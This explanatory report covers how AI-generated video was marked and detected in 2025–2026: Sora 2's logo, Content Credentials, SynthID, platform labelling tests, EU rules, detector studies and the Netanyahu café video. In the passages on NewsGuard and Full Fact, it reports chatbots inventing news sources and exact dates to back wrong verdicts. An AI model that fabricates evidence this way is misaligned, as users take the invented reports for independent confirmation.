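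The rhythm is weak or absent in some clips. On Gen-2, an older Runway model, the AUC is 30.7%, and on Veo 3.1 it is 57.9%, rising to 73.4% when the scan uses a larger picture. The rhythm is generally weaker in smaller pictures. When the team rebuilt real clips with a VAE and scanned them at about half that resolution, its median strength fell from 0.64 to 0.33. Halving the picture is one step in the reposting simulation, and a clip that someone has downloaded, shrunk and uploaded again would probably lose much of the rhythm too.

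## Sora 2 and the marks meant to identify generated video, 2025 to 2026

The rhythm that Sun and colleagues measured is a side effect of how some decoders work, and the next generator may not produce it. A company that owns a generator can instead add a trace on purpose. Its checking program then has to find only that trace, and the company can add the same one to every new model before release.

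OpenAI launched Sora 2, which generates short video clips with sound, at the end of September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company said that every clip would carry a visible watermark and signed metadata, and that it could also trace clips back to Sora with internal search tools. Google puts a hidden watermark, SynthID, in the output of its video models.

| Mark | Where it sits | What it reveals | How it gets lost |
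|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | On the picture | The generator's name, sometimes the user's | Someone removes it |
| Content Credentials | In the file, beside the picture and sound | Who signed, which tool, when | A platform or program saves the clip without them |
| Hidden watermark | Spread through the pixels or the sound | That one company's tools processed the clip | Heavy editing or compression |

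### The logo

Sora's logo moved around the frame, and later versions included the name of the clip's creator. The logo is the only one of the three marks that helps viewers who don't look for it.

OpenAI never put the logo on every Sora video. In October 2025 The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some clips without it. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials. The system card for Sora 2, OpenAI's safety document for the model, allowed this because it promised the marks only for the company's own products. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) promised the logo only on "many" clips.

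People removed the logo from Sora 2 videos, and within weeks of the launch The Washington Post found online services that offered to do it. Someone can also add the logo to camera footage, so both its presence and its absence are weak evidence of how a video was made.

### Content Credentials: a signed statement

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are on its steering committee.

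1. The company's software writes a statement, called a manifest, which records that a generative model made the clip, and usually which one and when.
2. It computes a hash of the video, a short code derived from the file's data. Unlike a perceptual hash, it changes completely if a single bit of the data does.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that names the company and contains the matching public key.
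4. The viewer's program computes the hash again, checks the signature with the public key, and looks up whether a recognised authority issued the certificate.

A viewer can do the last step by uploading the file to a public website. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service for developers, lists four states: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. Under the C2PA standard, a valid manifest has a correct signature and a matching hash, and a trusted one also has a signer on the list of recognised signers. An invalid manifest cannot serve as evidence, because the file or the statement may have changed after signing.

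When The Washington Post checked its own Sora clip, the credentials read "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Checking credentials involves no score or threshold. A valid signature shows that the holder of OpenAI's key made that statement about that exact file, but whether the statement is true depends on the signer.

Cameras can also sign their footage, and Sony and Nikon are members of the coalition. If the camera had signed and dated the old flood clip in 2021, and the credentials had stayed attached, the date alone would refute the caption presenting the flood as today's.

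The credentials seldom stay attached to a video. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove the metadata. Some Sora clips may never have had credentials. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user's report on the forum LessWrong, found them on clips downloaded without the visible logo but not on clips downloaded with it. The Post did find credentials on its clip, so practice may have varied between accounts or over time. Either way, the user's finding contradicts OpenAI's promise to put credentials on every clip.

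### SynthID: a mark in the pixels

A hidden watermark has to be too faint to see but strong enough for a program to detect. An old textbook scheme shows how it can be both.

Treat a frame as N brightness values between 0 and 255. The company keeps a secret pattern w that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, and it adds the pattern to the frame, so that every pixel becomes one level lighter or darker. To read the mark, a program takes each pixel's difference r from its surroundings, multiplies it by the pattern's value there, and averages:

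S = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ wᵢ

S is close to 1 in a marked frame and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the products cancel. If the differences vary by about 10 levels, S has a standard deviation of 10/√N, which is 0.01 for a frame of a million pixels. A marked frame therefore scores about 100 standard deviations above an unmarked one. If compression destroys nine tenths of the pattern, the gap is still about 10 standard deviations. A threshold of 5 standard deviations would wrongly flag about one unmarked frame in 3.5 million.

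The scheme fails if someone shifts or tilts the picture, because the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. Modern systems withstand such changes better because they use neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Google trained SynthID's two networks together, one to add the mark and one to find it, and in video SynthID marks every frame. Other systems add the mark during generation. *RobustSora* reviews several, including VideoShield, which writes the mark into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and Video Signature, which retrains part of the decoder so that it produces marked frames.

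Google designed SynthID to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, but OpenAI's announcement of its partnership with Google gives no error rates. In a guide for journalists, EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, warns that very heavy compression, filters or edits can make the SynthID check fail. Its staff also saw the check miss a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI.

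A positive result does not show that the content was entirely generated, because Google and OpenAI also mark content that their tools have only altered. A genuine photograph retouched with one of these tools can carry the watermark. The watermark also holds much less information than Content Credentials. In the sample result in OpenAI's guide, the fields for the model and the time are empty.

### When there is no mark

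A missing mark does not prove that a video is real. According to OpenAI's guide, someone may have stripped the metadata, processing may have weakened the watermark, or an older model or another company's model may have made the file.

If half of the clips a fact-checker receives are generated, and a third of those still carry a readable mark, then a clip without a mark has a 40% chance of being generated. That is down only from 50%, so the fact-checker learns very little from the missing mark. Viewers who expect every generated clip to have a mark can also mistake an unmarked fake for a genuine clip.

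### What the platforms did with the marks

Marks reach ordinary viewers only if the platform reads them and shows a label. The Post uploaded its Sora clip to eight major social platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where viewers have to click to see it. All eight removed the Content Credentials. TikTok and LinkedIn had announced the year before that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video.

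That test used only one clip on each platform, so it can't provide a rate. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

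Indicator later repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled in the repeat test |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. Meta, for instance, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to what people made on its meta.ai site.

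A post gets a label only if the generator adds a mark, the upload preserves it, the platform reads it, and the platform displays the result. If each of these four steps succeeded 75% of the time, 32% of posts would get a label, which is close to the first result. Nobody has measured the steps separately. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

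These were also easy cases, because Indicator used well-known tools from companies that have promised to mark their output, and it did not report trying to disguise that output. Deliberate hoaxes would presumably get fewer labels.

### RobustSora: detectors that read the logo

If most of the fakes in a detector's training data have a visible logo, the detector can learn to look for the logo instead of traces of generation. *RobustSora* tested how much detectors do this, using 3,000 genuine clips and 3,500 generated by Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and Kling.

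The team trained most of its ten detectors on 5,200 of these clips, with the logos left in place, and tested all ten on the other 1,300. It then ran two more tests, one on the same fakes without their logos and one on the same genuine clips with a Sora 2 logo added. A detector that ignored the logos would score the same on all three tests.

| Detector | Fakes caught, with logo | Fakes caught, without logo | Genuine clips wrongly flagged, as recorded | Genuine clips wrongly flagged, with a Sora 2 logo |
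|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% | 69.3% | 13.6% | 22.2% |
| MViT V2 | 76.4% | 68.3% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| DeCoF | 73.1% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 28.4% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| D3, which needs no training | 69.5% | 63.0% | 25.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

Across all ten, the share of fake videos detected fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points without the logo. Adding the logo to real videos raised the false positive rate by up to 9 points, although the change for the two Qwen models was small enough to be due to chance.

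Erasing a logo means filling in a patch of every frame, so the detectors might have been reacting to the repair. To check this, the team repaired a patch of equal size elsewhere in each frame and left the logo alone. Six of the detectors then lost at most 2 points, so most of the original loss came from removing the logo itself. Losses were also larger where the logo was more prominent. Four detectors lost 11 to 14 points on videos from Sora 2, which has the most conspicuous logo, 5 to 9 on Kling, and 3 to 6 on Pika and Open-Sora 2, whose marks are fainter or sometimes absent.

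*RobustSora* presents the results as evidence that detectors learned the logo as a shortcut. This can't explain all the results, because D3 isn't trained on examples and its scores moved about as much as the others'. D3 measures how motion changes from frame to frame, and the team suggests that the logo disturbs this measurement. The shortcut explanation has better support for the trained detectors. When the team added fakes without logos and genuine clips with logos to the training data of the two strongest detectors, each regained between 3 and 4 points on both tests.

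The detectors keep most of their ability when the logo is removed, so they mainly rely on other evidence. But a published score on Sora 2 clips that still have their logos may overstate performance by more than ten points on the clips that matter most, those whose owners wanted to hide where they came from. Chatbots have also missed Sora clips that lacked the logo. The fake news badge in RA-Bench led detectors to classify generated clips as real.

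*RobustSora* did not test hidden watermarks, and whether detectors also pick those up by accident is unknown.

### After Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer version. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring Sora back. Clips already made with Sora are still in circulation.

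In May 2026, a few weeks after the app closed, OpenAI began adding its rival's watermark, SynthID, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, alongside Content Credentials. It also opened a page where anyone can upload an image and check for either mark. OpenAI argues that the two make up for each other's weaknesses, since the credentials hold more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. On 31 July it extended the watermark and the checker to audio.

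OpenAI's checker still doesn't accept video. Its page lists images, audio files and PDFs, and the developer service accepts images and audio. EBU reports that some journalists check screenshots from videos instead. Checking a screenshot from a Sora clip may well find nothing, because OpenAI announced SynthID for images and audio but never for Sora's video frames. According to the Post, Sora clips had hidden markers, but OpenAI kept the tool that reads them for internal use. Outsiders are left with the Content Credentials, if the clip had any and is an original download.

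Anyone can upload a video clip of up to 100 megabytes to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. This check made it possible to find the watermark in the fabricated clip of the Nepalese village. Meta and TikTok opened their own checkers in the summer of 2026. Each checker looks only for its own company's marks, so someone with a clip of unknown origin has to try them one after another. Even if none of them finds a mark, the clip could still be AI-generated.

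On 5 October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. A text watermark can deliberately add a statistical pattern, comparable to the missing tail that made Grover's text detectable. In one common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. People use favoured words about 50% of the time. If the model uses them 60% of the time, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations in a text of 200 tokens and 6.3 in one of 1,000, so short texts are hard to mark reliably. OpenAI lets only approved organisations, such as academic institutions, check text, and it reviews each application separately.

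### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out two separate duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which puts a machine-readable signal into the content, from labelling, which gives the viewer a visible notice.

Providers, the companies that offer a generator, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial in a machine-readable form. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the compliance dates, which an amending law settled in July. Generators that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December 2026.

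Since 2 August, deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a generator, have had to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The label must be visible when someone first encounters the item, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, so a note in the metadata isn't enough. Deployers must also label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

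The law leaves the choice of technique to a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, conclude that no single technique currently meets all four requirements, so signatories must use at least two for video: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and very short text is exempt. The watermark is compulsory for text longer than 200 tokens, although, according to the code, it may be less reliable there. The code also allows providers to restrict text checks to verified experts, as OpenAI does.

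Signatories must provide a way to detect their marks. They don't have to provide a tool for making visible marks or use forensic detection, which searches for traces and has been the focus of most research on fake video. Signatories must also preserve any marks already in the material users give their systems, and forbid users to remove them, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body.

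Article 50 places duties on those who make generators and those who use them professionally. It does not cover others who matter in a hoax, including people who use a generator for personal, non-professional purposes, people who merely repost a clip, and platforms that only host it. A California law signed in October 2025 does cover platforms, requiring large ones to make information about a file's origin conspicuously available.

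### Generators without marks

The strongest argument for marks is that they produce few false alarms. On the platform described earlier, 1% of 1,000,000 uploads are generated. If 40% of those carry a readable mark and the mark reader wrongly flags one genuine video in a million, it flags 4,000 generated videos and about one genuine one. The detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate caught 9,000 generated videos but also flagged 49,500 genuine ones. A platform could act automatically on the mark reader's flags but would need people to review the detector's.

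Marks also avoid the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, because a mark deliberately adds a difference between machine output and human work. If a check finds the mark in 95% of marked clips and in almost no camera footage, the total variation distance between the two is at least about 0.95, however realistic the clips look. For the same reason, nobody needs to retrain anything when a more realistic model comes out.

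The low false positive rate holds only as long as nobody forges the mark. *RobustSora* cites a benchmark, VideoMarkBench, in which attackers with full knowledge of the system defeated every hidden video watermark tested. They could remove marks and add them to genuine clips. *RobustSora* does not list SynthID among the methods tested. Still, the result explains why companies are cautious about their watermark readers. OpenAI limits how often anyone can query its service and forbids using repeated queries to work out how to evade the watermark. Grover's detector was open to the same kind of repeated probing.

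Marking is harder to ensure with open models, because someone who runs a generator on their own computer controls the step that adds the mark. Building the mark into the decoder makes it harder to leave out, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Four of the nine generators in RA-Bench were open models.

Some companies may not cooperate. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section of the EU code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). ByteDance, Kuaishou and xAI, which make Seedance, Kling and Grok Imagine, had not. The legal duty still applies to them in the EU, and TikTok, which ByteDance founded, puts credentials and hidden watermarks on its own tools' output. But a hoaxer can choose any generator in the world and will prefer one that leaves no mark.

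A clip can mislead people even when its mark works. TikTok had labelled the wave clip, for example, but it reappeared on Threads as news.

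## Detection tools in use in 2026: chatbots, newsrooms and genuine footage called fake

People usually see an unmarked clip as a post on their phone, and they won't run a research detector on it. Some ask a chatbot whether it is real. Others upload it to a commercial detector and post a screenshot of the score. These tools miss many fakes, and in 2026 people also used them to dismiss genuine footage.

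### Asking a chatbot

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in January 2026 (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts used Sora to make 20 clips, each showing a claim that NewsGuard had already found to be false. They removed the Sora logo from a copy of each clip with a free online tool and uploaded both versions to each chatbot. For each clip they asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. An answer failed if the chatbot called the clip real, denied that it was AI-generated or declined to judge.

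| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots did much better with the logo because most of them could read it, though Grok sometimes misinterpreted it. Grok described a clip of Pakistan supposedly handing fighter jets to Iran as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

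Some of the wrong answers included invented evidence. Asked about a clip of an American immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it, and placed it at the border with Mexico. All three chatbots said a clip of an airline employee removing a passenger for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat was real. An answer with invented evidence is worse for the user than no answer, because a made-up news report looks like a second source.

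OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of tests. NewsGuard would have counted declining to answer as a failure, although by OpenAI's account it would have been the accurate response. Google said it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. In a side test, Gemini identified all five images from Google's generator after NewsGuard had removed their visible marks.

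NewsGuard's test contained no genuine clips, so its failure rates measure only missed fakes, and a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. Chomnalez and Marchl didn't name the model versions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes the versions were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In the later RA-Bench tests of June and July, GPT-5.5 called nearly every generated clip real, so at least one newer ChatGPT model had the same weakness. Neither test covers models released later in the year.

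Full Fact ran a longer trial during its own fact-checking. From February, just before publishing each article, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim they were checking. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, some of them about text. Grok accepted an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its correction. ChatGPT placed a fire in Glasgow on a named street in Tel Aviv, citing an Israeli outlet and an exact date.

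Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used its service for developers and had supplied links to posts instead of the files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But by then, Gemini could find Full Fact's articles on those claims online.

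Chatbots do better when asked about a claim in words. In August NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. A chatbot can look up a claim, but to judge an unmarked clip that nobody has written about, it would have to recognise traces of generation, which most of these models can't do reliably.

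### The New York Times's test of detectors

Commercial detectors are built for the task, so they should do better than chatbots. For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes*, New York Times reporters ran more than 1,000 scans in early 2026 with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. They tested generated and genuine images, video, audio and music, as well as real photographs they had edited with AI.

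Most tools recognised a simple fake, a picture of two people laughing that the reporters had made with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT itself did not recognise it moments later. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The tools had more trouble with an invented scene of a seaside port, possibly because companies train some detectors mainly on faces, to prevent fraud.

Only a few of the tools accepted video, and their results were mixed. Of the seven that could check audio, Sensity and Resemble.ai did best, even with heavily altered recordings. The tools were better at recognising genuine images than fake ones, and did well on genuine video such as iPhone recordings and downloaded news clips. They did poorly on real photographs with AI edits. Most classified a picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis as real, although the White House had altered it before posting it.

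Many of the companies replied that no detector is right all the time, and several were about to release major updates. The article gives no error rates, so it can't show which tool is best. It recommends using detectors to support a suspicion and checking their results against other evidence, such as official photographs or news reports.

### A genuine video rated 96.9% AI-generated

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By the second week of March a rumour had spread that an Iranian strike had killed Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

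Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video on 12 March. In a low-resolution still from it, part of his palm looked like a sixth finger. Fact-checkers soon explained the illusion, but *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that when X users asked Grok, it answered that the hand clearly showed six fingers, a classic sign of AI. Two months earlier, Grok had failed to recognise 95% of NewsGuard's unmarked fakes.

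On 15 March Netanyahu posted a second video, in which he orders coffee at the Sataf café on the edge of Jerusalem and holds up both hands. X users shared a result from Hive, a commercial detector, that rated the clip 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and presented it as proof that he was dead. Other tools gave the opposite result, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026). Grok labelled this video a deepfake too, NDTV reported. The next day an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), listed the clip as a suspected deepfake. The entry's summary was written by AI.

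Journalists authenticated it mainly by ordinary means:

- **Place.** Reuters compared the interior with older pictures of the café, according to CP24's *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026). Tuquero matched the beams and shelves to a video from September 2025.
- **Date.** The café had posted its own photographs and videos of the visit that Sunday. Sceptics thought that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but two researchers at Northwestern University read it as 2026.
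- **Witnesses.** A reporter from NDTV went to the café two days after the visit and confirmed that it had taken place.
- **Forensic analysis.** GetReal Security, a company that Hany Farid co-founded, found no signs of AI in the picture or the sound. The Northwestern researchers' analysis gave mixed results.

The café's own pictures are probably the strongest evidence, because a forger would have had to fake those too or persuade the staff to help.

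Chowdhury also sent the clip to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service run by the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. They used detectors for lip movements, face swaps, inconsistent pixels and patterns of motion. Some tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts put down to the strong contrast between the cup and the jacket. None of the three teams found significant evidence of manipulation.

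Hive hasn't explained why it flagged the clip, but the blurred background is the likely cause. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, suggest a filter or light edit, and the WITNESS experts suggest a phone's portrait mode. Modern phones use AI for such effects, so AI may have altered part of the picture, but the video did not mislead anyone about where Netanyahu was or whether he was alive.

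Earlier that month, a fake clip had circulated that supposedly showed Tel Aviv under bombardment. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026* (2026) reports that Hive rated it 98.3% likely to be AI-generated and Sightengine 98%. Hive had given the genuine video 96.9%, so its scores alone could not have shown which of the two was real.

Viewers couldn't simply trust the source either. Early in the war, Netanyahu's official account had posted a clip of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the picture was real and the voice AI-generated. Fabricated clips of his death were also circulating. University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video* reports that fact-checkers at BOOM, where Chowdhury works, exposed one of them using DeepFake-o-Meter, a university tool,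 and visible inconsistencies in the footage. In the same episode, another detector helped discredit a genuine video.

Netanyahu posted two more videos, on 16 and 17 March. Sceptics noticed that a ring seemed to vanish in the first, almost certainly because of compression or dropped frames. X users cited the ring and called the footage fake in a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate.

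### Which genuine pictures detectors flag

Blachez and colleagues then tested how often this happens with still images. They took 15 genuine photographs of the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth, and made two altered copies of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. For the light edit, they asked the chatbot to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. They ran all 45 images through five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as a flag.

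| Detector | Genuine photos flagged | Lightly edited photos flagged | Heavily edited photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(For Hive's last figure, the published count of nine out of 15 doesn't match the published percentage.)

The two detectors that never flagged a genuine photograph also missed more heavy edits than any of the others. Detectors that raise fewer false alarms usually miss more fakes, but the companies also disagree about what their tools should flag. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that it classifies a real image with an AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant to flag images that are fully generated or heavily edited. A light edit should therefore trigger ScamAI's tool but not Sightengine's,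 and neither company would consider its result a mistake. At least one detector gave a different result from the rest on 35 of the 45 images.

Hive flagged none of the 15 genuine photographs, but with so few images its actual false positive rate could still be nearly 20%. That result is therefore consistent with its error on the café video. Hive also flagged about a quarter of the lightly edited photographs, which the café clip resembled more than it did the untouched ones. This comparison is rough because a chatbot may redraw the whole picture when it edits a photograph, whereas a phone's blur does not.

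ZeroGPT's chief executive said that false alarms can also come from resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, all of which are common in pictures from war zones. This could explain why the New York Times reporters, who tried iPhone recordings and ordinary news clips, had fewer problems with genuine material. If this explanation is right, detectors are most likely to wrongly flag genuine pictures when people most want to know whether they are real.

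### The liar's dividend

People caught on camera can benefit from doubts like these. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone can dismiss genuine evidence as fake and escape the consequences. In the café case, strangers dismissed the video and Netanyahu wanted viewers to believe it, but the doubt worked in the same way.

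Two studies have measured whether falsely claiming "deepfake" helps a politician. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

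Among people who had read about the scandal, the false claim cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%, according to the researchers' summary in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*. It worked better than an apology or silence. Among people who had watched the scandal on video, the claim made no significant difference except in one study, where blaming opponents helped. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could wipe out the gain.

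Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that genuine video is so resistant to false claims that it is fake. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. The participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

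The German result is weaker evidence against the American one than it looks, because Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, and apologising for being drunk at work is damaging. The American video experiments compared the lie with no response. The German participants did become more inclined to think the video manipulated after reading the lie, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage from lying (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may come from the harm done by admitting fault. An experiment that included the lie, an apology and no response would separate the two effects.

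One result does suggest that video has lost some of its authority. Participants rated how manipulated the clip seemed, with 4 meaning undecided. For one politician, those who had read the apology averaged 4.09, so on average they were unsure whether the clip was genuine even though the politician had accepted that it was.

Neither experiment found that a false deepfake claim lowered trust in the media in general. In both, the politician had no detector score to cite. A claim that cites a score such as "96.9%" might persuade more people than a bare denial, but nobody seems to have tested this.

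### How fact-checkers combine evidence

In GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, two members of WITNESS advise journalists to use a detector as a starting point, alongside a reverse image search (looking for earlier copies of a picture), geolocation (matching what is visible to a known place) and an analysis of shadows. In their own tests from February 2024, simple edits misled some detectors. One tool recognised a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, but classified it as real after they cropped and enlarged part of it. Another classified a deepfake of Barack Obama as genuine after they lowered the resolution and cut the end of the clip. The tools have changed since then, but reposting still defeated the fine-tuned detectors in RA-Bench.

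They also advise journalists to publish which tools they used, what those tools can't do and how to read the scores. Anyone who uploads a sensitive recording to an online detector should consider who will store it, because the footage could endanger the people in it.

Tal Hagin, an analyst who specialises in verifying online material, told Chowdhury that the standard of evidence should depend on the claim. Proving that a random TikTok video is AI-generated takes much less evidence than proving the same of a video on an official government account. For example, if a detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 90/5 = 18. If an anonymous clip is as likely to be fake as genuine, the odds after a flag are 18 to 1. If the clip comes from a source that posts one fake for every 500 genuine videos, the odds after a flag are 18 to 500, so the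 clip is still about 96% likely to be genuine.

A second detector multiplies the odds by another factor of 18 only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. They often won't be, since a blurred background or heavy compression can mislead several tools at once. An earlier copy of the clip or another witness's photograph is better evidence than another score because it can't fail for the same reason.

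European broadcasters used no detector to verify an air strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. They found the school on satellite images, identified two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings from their signs in Farsi, and matched eyewitness videos to the area, according to EBU Spotlight. Some X users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake picture of the damage, and Grok told users for hours that the picture was old. The picture was genuine and unrelated to the 2021 attack in Kabul that the accusers linked it to.

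A detector of Google's watermark did help with another picture from Minab, of a child's bloodstained schoolbag, which the Iranian embassy in Austria had posted. It showed that Google's AI had made the picture. The deaths were real, and one Reddit user commented that the picture's meaning was real too, but people who want to deny a real attack can cite a fabricated photograph of it.

Human rights groups now expect someone to call any damaging recording AI-generated, so they have genuine footage checked through WITNESS's service before they publish it. The detectors and experts must then establish that a video is real, which is harder than finding one trace of a fake. The experts can only report that they found no such trace, so the groups still need evidence of where and when the video was filmed.

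TrueMedia, the site whose submissions went into Deepfake-Eval-2024, has moved to Georgetown University and is rebuilding its service. TrueMedia's *Tools* describes a platform that combines several detectors and has a person check every decision a model makes. The platform checks separately whether an image or recording is AI-generated and whether a text is true. Access is by request, and video support is still "to come".

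In the summer of 2026, Nvidia released a detector for newsrooms that looks for statistical traces in the picture and doesn't need a watermark. The EBU reports mixed results from the demonstration version.

### Searching for a known face

TikTok began to offer its deepfake detection tool worldwide on 20 November 2026, according to AFP's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Politicians and users with many followers can use it to find and report AI-generated videos that show them without their consent. YouTube has a tool that does the same for its creators.

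These tools have a much simpler task than a general detector because they start from a known face. The program searches for videos in which a particular person appears, and that person can confirm more reliably than any model whether they said those words. This suits impersonation, where the damage depends on viewers recognising the victim. It doesn't help with a fake video of a flood, or with impersonation of private individuals who aren't eligible for the program.

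Finding a politician's face in a clip also doesn't establish that the clip is fake, since genuine recordings contain the same face. A politician could report an embarrassing genuine clip as AI-generated, which would be an example of the liar's dividend. The platform would then still have to solve the general problem of deciding whether a machine made a clip.

### What a wrong flag costs

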